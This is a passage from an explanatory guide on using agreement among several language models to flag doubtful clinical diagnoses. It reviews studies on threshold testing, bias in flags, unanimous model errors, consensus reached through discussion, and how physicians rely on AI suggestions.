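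The correction makes a large difference in practice. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) evaluated it on questions about medical images, using confidence scores from single models. When thresholds were chosen only because they had kept errors to 20% on past questions, errors on new questions exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 trials. With thresholds that had passed the test, this happened in 1 of 210 trials. The test also reduced coverage, since many scores had no threshold that passed at 20%, and none had one that passed at 5%.

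Candidate thresholds must not depend on the results used to test them. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) describes a system that selects thresholds on one set of cases and tests them on another. Separating the cases matters less for a panel of five models, because the number of models already determines the possible thresholds.

### What the guarantee assumes

The test assumes that the past cases are independent and that future cases come from the same population. If the clinic calibrates its flag in summer, an influenza season could violate the second assumption, as could a new source of referrals. The guarantee covers an average over unflagged patients, so it doesn't apply to any one diagnosis or disease.

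Cases are not independent when the same patient appears several times. Khanmohammadi and colleagues had five models answer each question. They found that, for one confidence score, counting the five answers as separate evidence would have certified 26.9% of answers instead of 6.0%, but the threshold that produced the larger figure broke the 20% limit on new questions. A clinic should therefore count each patient once, regardless of the number of visits or models.

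The clinic can check these assumptions on new cases. If it applies its four-vote rule to the next 300 patients, it can expect about 204 unflagged cases, with about 24 errors among them. If it finds 45 errors, the new patients probably differ from the old ones, since even a true error rate of 15% would produce 45 or more errors less than 1% of the time.

### Comparing the panel with simpler signals

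A flag that picked 320 of the 1,000 cases at random would catch about 64 of the 200 errors. The panel catches 120, but a cheaper method, such as checking the self-consistency of the clinic's best model, might catch as many.

The comparison is fair only if both methods flag about the same number of cases and predict errors in the diagnosis the doctor will see. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) makes the first point about biomedical questions, where a small difference in accuracy could arise just because one method answered more of them.

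Suppose, again with invented numbers, that self-consistency also flags 320 cases and catches 105 errors. The panel catches 35 errors that self-consistency misses, and self-consistency catches 20 that the panel misses. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. So even 1,000 cases would leave some doubt about whether the other four models were worth paying for.

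How consistently a model repeats its own answer may be a poor guide to how difficult a case is. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reports on 12 models that each made the same clinical decisions ten times. The typical model gave at least nine identical answers in 82% of cases, and there was no evidence that its answers varied more where physicians disagreed. The decisions involved value judgments, though, so disagreement among physicians did not necessarily mean that a model was wrong.

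A second alternative is to predict difficulty from features of the case, such as the patient's age, main complaint and number of existing illnesses. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained a simple program on the wording of each question, without the image or the model's answer. It ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the best ready-made confidence score on all three of their datasets. If a similar program does as well as the panel on a clinic's own cases, the models' disagreement mostly reflects that some kinds of cases are hard, which doctors may already know.

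### Flags that fire unevenly

Agreement can also depend on who the patient is. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, wrote 1,152 synthetic vignettes and gave them to ten model configurations from five families. Half described clear anorexia nervosa, which the models almost always diagnosed, and the other half were ambiguous. Matched vignettes had identical clinical text and differed only in an introduction that stated the patient's sex, ethnicity, age, income level and English proficiency, and whether they lived in a city.

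The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when several raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Across the ambiguous vignettes it was 0.410. It was 0.453 for female patients and 0.307 for male patients, and varied even more by ethnicity:

| Stated ethnicity | Fleiss' kappa | Diagnosed with anorexia | Diagnosed with depression | Chance that two models agree |
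|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.127 | 46% | 15% | 40–46% |
| Black | 0.297 | 16% | 62% | 60–62% |
| White | 0.412 | 25% | 25% | 56–63% |
| Latine | 0.477 | 7% | 71% | 76–77% |

("Latine" is a gender-neutral term for Latino and Latina.) The last column and the 15% are calculated here from the published figures, assuming kappa used the paper's four diagnostic categories. A flag depends on this plain agreement, not on kappa. Kappa is much lower for Black patients than for white patients, but plain agreement is about the same, because the models diagnosed depression in most Black patients and so would often have matched by chance.

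A flag for low agreement would probably mark Asian patients most often and Latine patients least often, even when their symptoms are the same. The models agreed most about Latine patients, whose diagnoses had also shifted furthest towards depression. Adding models does not cancel a bias they share, and all ten configurations diagnosed depression more often in Black patients than in white patients.

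The study doesn't establish whose diagnoses were wrong, because the ambiguous vignettes have no confirmed answer. In the published example, the patient is withdrawn and denies any preoccupation with food or weight, which fits depression at least as well as anorexia. The models also had to name a single diagnosis, and many were old or small, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. These differences may therefore be larger or smaller in a panel of current models, but a clinic should check for them.

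An acceptable overall error rate can hide a group for which the flag works badly. Suppose that the 1,000 invented cases come from two groups of patients, with the same 20% error rate in each:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 700 | 300 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 140 | 60 |
| Flagged cases | 260 | 60 |
| Errors caught | 102 (73%) | 18 (30%) |
| Error rate among unflagged cases | 38 of 440 (8.6%) | 42 of 240 (17.5%) |

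Together the groups have the same 80 errors in 680 unflagged cases, a rate that passed the test for a 15% limit, but group 2 alone is above that limit. The clinic should compare the groups on the error rate among unflagged cases and the share of errors caught. Equal flag rates would not necessarily be fairer, since one group may have harder cases. The clinic should also run Learn then Test separately for each group that is large enough.

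For smaller groups, the clinic can follow McCalla and colleagues' design by taking past cases in which ethnicity should not affect the diagnosis, changing only the stated ethnicity, and counting how often the flag appears or disappears. This needs no confirmed diagnoses. The clinic could also leave ethnicity out of the prompt, but it would have to test that too, and leaving out sex or age would often remove useful medical information. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) encourages researchers to report on bias and fairness alongside accuracy, and the clinic's validation report could do the same.

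### Retesting after a model update

Switching to a new model can change the diagnoses a great deal, even if both models come from the same company. On the ambiguous eating-disorder vignettes, Claude 3 Haiku diagnosed anorexia in 45.6% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 12.9%. A clinic may also be unable to go back to the old model. When McCalla and colleagues wanted to run an extra check, the supplier had already retired both Claude models.

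The clinic should therefore save the old panel's answers as well as the cases. After an update, it runs the saved cases through the new panel and compares the two sets of answers. Where the leading diagnosis is unchanged, the earlier mark still applies, so clinicians only need to mark the diagnoses that changed. The clinic then repeats the threshold test and recalculates any probabilities it displays.

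Repeated testing on the same cases weakens the guarantee. If each test has a 5% risk of passing an unsafe threshold, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten updates could reach 40%. Adding recent cases and removing the oldest reduces this problem and keeps the test set similar to the clinic's current patients. A supplier may change a model without announcing it, so between updates the clinic can follow up a random sample of unflagged patients each month.

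## When all the answers agree and are wrong

No threshold on agreement can catch a wrong diagnosis that all the models share, because it gets the same top score as a correct unanimous diagnosis. In the invented set of 1,000 cases, 36 of the 450 unanimous diagnoses were wrong. Calibration or a different measure of divergence would not separate them from the correct ones, because any score calculated from the votes is the same for all 450 and so has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 among them. To find the 36 errors, the clinic needs information beyond the votes, such as the models' reasons, new evidence, or a physician's opinion.

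### How often unanimous answers are wrong

*Unanimously Wrong* describes ProbeGuard, a program that decides whether an AI system should answer a medical question or refer it to a clinician. The main tests used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, which answered every question eight times.

| Question set | Unanimous at the first attempt | Wrong among these | Unanimous and wrong, out of all questions |
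|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam) | 59% | 13.4% | 8% |
| MMLU-Pro, medical questions | 59% | 17.7% | 10% |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 55% | 22.3% | 12% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% | 23% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. On MedQA, the model's answers all agreed on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of them. On MedXpertQA, where the model did little better than guessing, unanimous answers were usually wrong.

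These are repeated samples from a small model that chose from listed options, so the rates may be very different for a panel of large models. The closest comparison is by Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, who gave twelve models from six providers 3,076 exam questions. All twelve were right on 1,448 and all twelve were wrong on 107. Some of the 107 drew several different wrong answers, so the count gives only an upper limit on unanimous error:

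highest possible error rate = all wrong / (all right + all wrong)

Smaller comparisons give similar limits. In *Comparison of Large Language Model Performance*, ChatGPT and Gemini each missed five of 83 neurology questions. On four questions, exactly one of them was right, so each must have missed two alone and both must have missed the same three. *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions* allows a similar calculation.

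| Panel | Questions | All models wrong | Highest possible error rate when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve models | 3,076 from four sets | 107 | 6.9% |
| The same twelve | 1,273 from MedQA | 12 | 1.8% |
| The best three of the twelve | 1,273 from MedQA | 68 at most | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro | 233 on genetics | 5 at most | 2.2% |
| ChatGPT and Gemini | 83 on neurology | 3 | 3.8% |

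The third row is the most relevant to a clinic. The twelve models include weak ones that prevent many unanimous votes, whereas Qwen 3.7 Plus, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro missed only 68, 68 and 71 MedQA questions. Even if their errors overlapped as much as possible, 5.4% of their unanimous answers would be wrong, compared with 13.4% for the small model. Because GPT-5.6 Luna missed only 68 questions, it correctly answered at least 32 of the 100 that the small model got unanimously wrong. Comparing the two models' answers would have shown a disagreement on at least those 32.

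Some of the 107 shared failures may be faults in the exams. At least eight of the twelve models chose the same "wrong" answer on 94 of them. Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the answer keys, and it flagged 65 of the 107 as wrong, outdated or ambiguous. But Claude is also a language model and may share the twelve models' mistakes, and no clinician settled the disputed questions.

Agreement is less reassuring on harder questions. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested panels of three open models on 200 radiology questions. The panel of the largest models (Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1) got 29 questions wrong by majority vote. On 14 of these, all three models chose the same wrong option, so a flag for any disagreement could have caught at most 15 of the 29 errors.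 When the models also received retrieved reference articles, the panel's errors fell to 26 but its unanimous errors rose to 18, so the flag could have caught at most eight.

Such errors can also be dangerous. All 34 models that Wind and colleagues tested individually got one diagnostic question in paediatric neuroradiology wrong, and 33 of them chose an option that a radiologist had marked as a plausible cause of serious harm or delay.

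All these figures come from multiple-choice questions. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from three of their four question sets, the models' mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Models make many more errors on open questions, but they also have more possible wrong answers to give, so the rate of unanimous error could rise or fall.

### Agreement reached by discussion

Some systems take more than one vote. ProbeGuard runs on top of one of these, described in *From Conflict to Consensus* (2026). If the model's eight answers differ, the system writes search queries about the disputed points, retrieves documents, shows the model those documents and the earlier answers, and has it answer eight more times. It repeats this until all eight answers agree or it has completed eight rounds.

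Agreement at the end of this process barely predicts whether the answer is right. Its AUROC was 0.512 on MedQA and no better on the other two main question sets. The main reason is that the system keeps going until agreement is complete, so nearly every question ends with a score of 8 out of 8. The prompt for the later rounds also includes an instruction to answer "towards lower entropy", which is in effect an instruction to converge.

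The first vote, before any discussion, was more informative, with an AUROC of 0.677. Answers that were unanimous from the start were wrong 13.4% of the time and those settled in the fourth round 58.2%, but a doctor who saw only the final "8 of 8" could not tell which kind of answer it was.

ProbeGuard tries to recover this lost information from the system's log. It combines 34 features, such as how quickly the answers converged, whether a minority answer persisted and whether new searches kept returning the same documents. On MedQA the combined score reached 0.696. The entropy of the first eight answers, a fairer comparison than 0.512, reached 0.681 without using the log. When the features taken from the model's written reasons were removed, the combined score fell to 0.682, so nearly all of the small gain over entropy came from those features rather than from the course of the discussion.

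Discussion has the same effect on panels of different models. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven providers judge whether computer programs were correct, first separately and then after seeing each other's verdicts and reasons. On the 291 programs with usable answers in every round, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of discussion, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Before discussion, at least one model had dissented on two thirds of the panel's errors, but after three rounds the panel was unanimous on every program it got wrong.

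Persuasion explains little of this rise in unanimity. When Shu showed the models only the others' verdicts, unanimity rose 91.5% as much as when they also saw the reasons. When the models reconsidered their answers with no information about the others, it still rose 79.6% as much. A clinic could therefore lose most of its warning signal just by asking each model to reconsider.

In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups of three models that split 2–1 before discussion and agreed unanimously afterwards settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. A clinic that flagged any case where the models disagreed would have flagged all of these cases before the discussion and none afterwards, even though the majority answer was usually the same.

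In *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debated questions from eight subjects, including health. On 23.9% of the questions they initially disagreed about, they ended up agreeing unanimously on a wrong answer. Each model also stated a probability for every option, and the researchers averaged these and kept every option above a cut-off set on past questions. In 81.9% of the wrong unanimous cases, this method did not narrow the options to one, so the question would have gone to a person. The stated probabilities can therefore show some doubt even when the models all choose the same answer. But a simple threshold on the averaged probability worked about as well, and the 81.9% figure does not show how many correct answers would also have gone to a person.

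### Agreement on the answer without agreement on the reasons

Models can reach the same answer for incompatible reasons. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives an example in which three copies of a model all recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat. The recommendation is correct, but each copy explains differently how the drug works, and the three explanations can't all be true.

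ProbeGuard's first check on unanimous answers looks for this kind of conflict. The idea is that a model that knows the answer will keep citing the same facts, while a model repeating a misconception has to invent a new justification each time. The program compares the eight explanations in four steps:

1. It looks at the last five sentences of each explanation and keeps up to three that contain words such as "therefore" or "most likely".
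2. For every pair of explanations, a language-inference model estimates the probability that the first conclusion implies the second, and the reverse.
3. The program keeps the lower of the two probabilities, so that each conclusion has to support the other.
4. It averages the results over all 28 pairs.

The check did only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.587 on unanimous MedQA answers and 0.613 on the medical questions from MMLU-Pro. One likely reason is that concluding sentences often just restate the chosen option, as in the paper's worked example, so the program compares conclusions more than reasons. Wrong answers can also share the same faulty reasoning. In one of the paper's cases, a patient develops pneumonia after a week in hospital. All eight answers give the cause as *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, which is common in pneumonia caught outside hospital, and none of the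 eight explanations takes the week in hospital into account.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, compared reasons across different models. Six models answered 150 MedQA questions and listed the three to five clinical concepts behind each answer. On average, two models gave the same answer 81.2% of the time, but the overlap between their lists of concepts was only 0.088. (Two lists of five with one concept in common have an overlap of 1/9, or 0.11.)

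The low overlap between models is less alarming than it looks, because two runs of the same model shared about as few concepts. When a model answered the same question ten times, its lists had an average overlap of only about 0.07. Much of the apparent disagreement probably comes from wording, since one list may say "cardiac anomalies" and another "overriding great vessel". A clinic faces the same problem when matching the names of diagnoses.

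Low overlap doesn't show that an answer is wrong either. MiniMax-M2.5 and MedGemma-27B agreed on 94% of the questions, but their concept overlap was only 0.093. Their individual accuracies imply that the answers they shared were right close to 90% of the time. Bolla and colleagues recommend requiring agreement on the concepts as well as the answer, but with overlaps this low, that rule would reject nearly every answer. They also did not test whether answers with more shared concepts are more often right.

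A second test in the same study may be more useful. The researchers deleted each cited concept from the question and asked the model again. Deleting a concept changed the answer 21.2% of the time on average when the original answer was right, compared with 39.8% when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues take the low figure for right answers as a sign that models reach them by shortcuts and add the reasons later. A simpler explanation is that several findings often point to the same diagnosis, so a sound answer stays the same when any one of them is removed. If so, an answer that changes easily is a warning. Repeated runs may already give the same warning, however, because the answers that changed most easily also tended to vary more when the model was simply asked the same question again.

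Making the stated reasons more alike does not solve the problem. Wang and Yang told the copies of their model to support every claim with a named medical fact and to respond to each other's claims. On one set of medical questions, the similarity of the copies' reasoning after discussion rose from 0.769 to 0.914. But imposing a common format makes texts more similar whether or not they are right, and Wang and Yang say that their measure does not assess correctness.

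### Searching for evidence against the answer

ProbeGuard's second check challenges the unanimous answer directly:

1. The model writes two to four search queries designed to find evidence against the answer.
2. The system retrieves up to eight documents from its medical library.
3. The model answers eight more times with these documents in view. The prompt tells it to take the challenge seriously but to change its answer only if the evidence warrants it.
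4. The program records the keep rate, the share of the eight new answers that match the original one.

In the pneumonia case, one of the search queries was about infections caught in hospital after a stroke. All eight answers changed to *Staphylococcus aureus*, the correct one, once the retrieved documents were included. The question had already included the patient's week in hospital, and the search drew attention to it.

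Across the three main question sets, the majority abandoned a wrong unanimous answer in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases and a right one in 3.3% to 5.5%. Control tests on the 746 unanimous MedQA answers show that the content of the documents makes the difference:

| Instruction | Documents | Wrong answers abandoned | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge the answer | Counter-evidence | 14.0% | 4.2% |
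| Challenge the answer | None | 0% | 0% |
| Challenge the answer | From unrelated questions | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Neutral | Counter-evidence | 12.0% | 3.6% |

Wrong unanimous answers were abandoned more often than right ones, but abandonment is a poor way to flag errors. On MedQA there were 100 wrong unanimous answers and 646 right ones, so the rates in the first row correspond to 14 wrong answers abandoned and about 27 right ones. Flagging these 41 answers would miss 86 of the 100 errors, and about two thirds of the flags would be on right answers. The error rate among the remaining answers would fall only from 13.4% to 12.2%. If a stronger panel's unanimous answers were wrong 5% of the time, then at the same rates only about one flag in seven would mark an error.

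The keep rate is more informative than a yes or no, because an answer the model keeps in five of eight attempts is more doubtful than one it keeps in all eight. Its AUROC was 0.642 on MedQA and ranged from 0.638 to 0.729 across all models and question sets. Some models change their answers more readily than others, so a clinic could not use the same cut-off for every model. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, changed up to 54.2% of its wrong unanimous answers, but also up to 28.3% of its right ones.

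### Combining the checks

The keep rate and the comparison of reasons together reached an AUROC of 0.685 on the unanimous MedQA answers. The average probability that the model assigned to the words of its own reply reached 0.680 and needs no extra queries. All three combined reached 0.730. A clinic whose supplier provides these probabilities should try them first.

The researchers then used Learn then Test, the method described earlier for choosing a threshold, to decide which unanimous answers the system could give without review. With an error limit of 15%, it could give 55.3% of these answers on average, and 9.0% of those were wrong. The answers held back based on the checks must have been wrong about 19% of the time, roughly twice as often.

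The 15% limit is easy to meet, however, because only 13.4% of all the unanimous answers were wrong. With roughly 1,400 solved unanimous cases, a clinic would have about an even chance of certifying all of these answers under that limit with no further checks. Adding more solved questions also raised the share of unanimous answers that ProbeGuard could give from 55.3% to 89.2%. A 10% limit is a better test of the checks. Under that limit, ProbeGuard could give 21.9% of the unanimous answers, with an observed error rate of 6.5%.

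The 15% limit on wrong answers holds only on average. In emergency medicine, 26.2% of the 42 unanimous answers were wrong, as were 19.1% of those that passed the checks. Forty-two questions are too few for a precise rate, but a clinic should still look at its urgent cases separately.

The search for counter-evidence took a median of 114 seconds per question, on top of the 72 seconds the system needed to answer. This delay may be acceptable for a referral letter but not for a patient with chest pain. The clinic could limit the delay by running the search only on unanimous cases where a missed diagnosis would do the most harm.

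The researchers tested ProbeGuard on three models of about 8 billion parameters, within one system and on multiple-choice questions. They have not tested it on a panel of different models or with clinicians. Open diagnosis would also need a different search, because there are no listed options to find evidence for. The program could take alternatives from the lower-ranked diagnoses on the models' lists. If all five models put pneumonia first and two also list pulmonary embolism, it could search for evidence that favours an embolism. If the patient's disease is on none of the lists, the program would have to find it from the notes alone.

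## Showing agreement and flags to clinicians

The same vote can lead a doctor to different conclusions, depending on how the clinic words it:

| Wording | What a doctor may infer | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| "90% confidence" | The patient has a 90% chance of having this disease | Nothing, unless the clinic has checked how often past diagnoses with this score were right |
| "9 of 10 models listed this" | Nine separate opinions favour this diagnosis | Nine lists contain it, perhaps in last place |
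| "Low agreement: review" | This diagnosis is probably wrong, and those without a flag are safe | Flagged diagnoses are usually wrong more often than unflagged ones |

A count of the models that suggested a diagnosis is the safest wording because the doctor can check it against the models' lists. The wording should distinguish models that listed the diagnosis from those that ranked it first. Even then, the count overstates the support if the models share errors.

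If the clinic has a track record, it can replace a bare "70%" with "right in 63 of 90 past cases with this vote", so the doctor can see what the figure refers to. No wording will affect everyone in the same way. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), an online experiment, compared raw probabilities, calibrated probabilities, calibrated frequencies and no uncertainty information. Among people who had first disagreed with the AI, some were much more likely than others to switch to its answer.

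A flag is a reason to review a diagnosis, but it doesn't show that the diagnosis is wrong. In the invented set of 1,000 cases, most flagged diagnoses were right and some unflagged ones were wrong.

### A sample report

For the patient with sudden chest pain, the clinic's screen could look like this (the reasons, missing tests and track record are invented):

| Part of the report | Text |
|---|---|
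| Case flag | None. 2 of 3 models put the same diagnosis first, which meets the clinic's threshold. |
| Most support | **Pulmonary embolism:** first on 2 of 3 lists, included on 3 of 3. **Pneumonia:** first on 1 of 3 lists, included on 3 of 3. |
| Dangerous to miss | **Aortic dissection:** 1 of 3 lists, low agreement. Model C's reason: blood pressure differs between the arms. **Heart attack:** 1 of 3 lists, low agreement. Model B's reason: the pain began during exertion. |
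| Other suggestions (click to open) | **Pericarditis:** 1 of 3 lists, low agreement. |
| Missing from the notes | Heart tracing (ECG); blood test for heart damage. |
| Track record | When 2 of 3 models shared a first choice, it was right in 84 of 150 past cases (56%). |
| What the counts are not | They are not the chance that this patient has the disease. All three models can be wrong together, so the absence of a flag does not confirm a diagnosis. |

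The track record of 56% makes it harder to misread "2 of 3" as a 67% probability. The "dangerous to miss" label has to be at least as prominent as "low agreement", or a doctor could take the low agreement as a reason to ignore the aortic dissection.

If model C had put aortic dissection first, each model would have had a different first choice and the case would have been flagged. The words "low agreement" alone would give the doctor little to act on. A better flag would read: "The models put three different diagnoses first. Only model C cites a difference in blood pressure between the arms. Check this before starting blood thinners."

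### What wrong suggestions do to physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., NEJM AI, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured the harm from wrong suggestions. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically.

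Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o if they chose. Half the physicians got the model's unmodified suggestions. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know the group assignments then graded the answers.

| | Unmodified suggestions | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
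|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3–19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0–26.6) |

The reasoning score covered the differential, the evidence for and against it, and the proposed next steps. The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases, so if the groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the loss on the three with errors was about 28 points. Yet using the suggestions was optional, and only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

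The trial shows what can happen when a doctor receives a wrong suggestion without a warning. It did not test agreement flags, so it does not show whether a warning would have helped.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from following wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. If a panel of models does well on routine patients, clinicians could come to trust it in the same way before a hard case arrives.

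Asking doctors to consider how much they trust the AI may not be enough. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, physicians read patients' histories and an AI system's lists of possible diagnoses. A step meant to calibrate their trust did not make them more accurate, and the physicians who completed it overestimated the system's accuracy by about 30%. They had no material showing them when they trusted the system too much. A measured track record might provide this.

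### How people respond to agreement

None of the experiments described here showed clinicians how much a panel of language models agreed. The closest, *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), tested 348 lay people. Participants predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They gave an initial answer, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then gave a final answer. Each adviser was a decision tree, a simple program, and was right in exactly 70% of cases. GPT-4o put the decision trees' reasons into words.

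Three advisers led to more accurate answers than one on two of the three tasks, and five brought no further gain. The following results are for three advisers:

| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice, unanimous panel | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| Switched to right advice, split panel | 46% | 31% | 37% |
| Kept own right answer against a unanimous wrong panel | 21% | 42% | 32% |
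| Kept own right answer against a wrong majority | 60% | 75% | 65% |

Participants were more likely to accept good advice when the panel was unanimous, but also more likely to abandon a correct answer. Those who had first disagreed with a unanimous panel gave the right final answer 53% to 57% of the time, only slightly better than the 47% to 51% after a split vote. In panels of five, advice improved accuracy after a 4–1 vote but not after a 3–2 vote.

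In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of showing agreement. They asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced and gave them overall advice from GPT-5.1. Half also saw the model's separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two verdicts agreed.

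| | Verdicts hidden | Verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agree: followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Verdicts agree: rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts disagree: followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Verdicts disagree: rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Showing agreement made people follow the advice more, even though agreement said nothing about whether it was right. Accuracy still rose, because most of the advice was right:

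0.75 × 9.2 − 0.25 × 12.5 = 3.8 percentage points

That is about 6.9 more cases of following right advice and 3.1 more of following wrong advice per 100 decisions. The display does more harm than good if following wrong advice is over 2.2 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. The exact ratio won't carry over from car buyers to doctors, but the harm from wrong advice could easily exceed that threshold if it leads a doctor to miss an aortic dissection.

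Showing disagreement had almost no effect. Participants received no explanation of what it meant, and in this experiment it did not predict error. Disagreement in a diagnostic panel usually does predict error to some extent, so doctors might learn to use it. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict and explaining what the conflict means for reliability, but they have not tested this.

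Other experiments found that conflicting advice affects people. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found that second opinions reduced over-reliance on an AI model but also made people reject more of the model's good advice. The effect depended on how often the second opinions agreed with the model, not on their stated source.

Showing clinicians a specific contradiction may be more useful than showing a general sign of disagreement. Mishra and colleagues cite *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) for the finding that inconsistencies within an explanation reduced reliance specifically on wrong answers. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) recommends showing clinicians any claims that cannot both be true, instead of merging them into a consensus. The sample screen partly does this by showing model C's reason.

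Evidence on showing uncertainty to clinicians is also limited. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, radiologists saw an AI system's certainty only together with a heatmap, so the separate effect of each is unknown. The certainty was also not calibrated.

### Choosing what to show, and when

**All lists or a summary.** Full lists let the doctor check the matching and find minority diagnoses, while a summary takes less time to read. The best evidence comes from treatment decisions. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US critical care physicians six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The advice came from a single AI system in one of three formats:

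| Advice | Best treatments chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% |

The only statistically clear difference was between showing the recommended treatment and showing the options to avoid. No format was clearly better than no advice. Physicians would have chosen a best treatment only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the single recommendation. Instead, they corrected much of the bad advice, often by choosing a slightly different dose or combination. A doctor cannot fix a wrong diagnosis with a similar small adjustment, because diagnoses such as aortic dissection and pulmonary embolism are different conditions.

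Some physicians who saw several options found them confusing. One wrote that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". A short summary with the full lists one click away is a reasonable compromise, provided that the summary includes dangerous minority diagnoses, which MEDLEY's tiers could hide.

**Every case or only doubtful ones.** Showing an agreement score for every case gives doctors more information, since agreement is some evidence of accuracy. But the experiments with lay people suggest that a high score would also make wrong diagnoses more persuasive. Flagging only doubtful cases avoids this, although doctors may then assume that unflagged diagnoses are correct and overlook the errors among them. A clinic that worries most about missed errors could show the counts for unflagged cases only when a doctor clicks to see them, and always display the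 statement that the absence of a flag does not confirm a diagnosis.

*Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* slightly supports using AI selectively. The radiologists' AUROC was 0.830 without AI, 0.840 with AI on every case, and 0.843 when the AI's opinion counted only in uncertain cases. The last two figures are almost the same, and the study did not use disagreement within a panel.

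Doctors who see too many flags could also learn to ignore them. At the rates in the invented set of 1,000 cases, a doctor who sees 25 patients a day would get eight flags, five of them on correct diagnoses. None of the physician experiments described here used such a flag, so they can't show how often doctors would dismiss it or how much time they would spend on it. The clinic should record both from the start.

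Showing the lists before the doctor makes a diagnosis could prompt a question or a test while the patient is still in the room. Showing them afterwards preserves the doctor's independent opinion and lets the clinic count how often doctors change a right diagnosis to a wrong one after seeing the lists. For routine use, it is better to ask the doctor for a quick working diagnosis first. This does not remove the pressure to conform, since Tsuchiya and Baba's participants all answered first and still gave up many correct answers. In an emergency, a warning about a dangerous diagnosis should not wait for the doctor to enter a working diagnosis.

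Sending flagged cases to a second physician ensures that each flag leads to a specific action. But it takes time, and physicians may miss the same diagnoses as the models, as they did in most of the primary care cases that all five AI systems got wrong. The second physician should read the notes before seeing the models' lists or the first physician's diagnosis, for the same reason that the models should answer separately. If there are too few physicians to review every flagged case, the clinic can start with those where an error would do the most harm.

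### What the FDA expects users to be told

US law excludes some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that is not legally binding. One of the conditions in the law is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. To meet it, the FDA recommends telling users:

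1. The software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for.
2. What medical information it needs, how to obtain it and how good the data must be.
3. In plain language, how the developers built and tested it, what data they relied on and what clinical studies found, including any groups of patients in whom its performance is untested or varies widely.
4. The relevant facts about the individual patient and what is unknown, such as missing or unexpected input values.

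Developers may use another approach if it also allows independent review. To avoid overload, the guidance recommends putting the information that matters most for the decision first and making further detail available. Along with the agreement count, the clinic's screen or its accompanying documents would need to explain how the panel's models produce the lists, how well the panel has performed and which results are missing.

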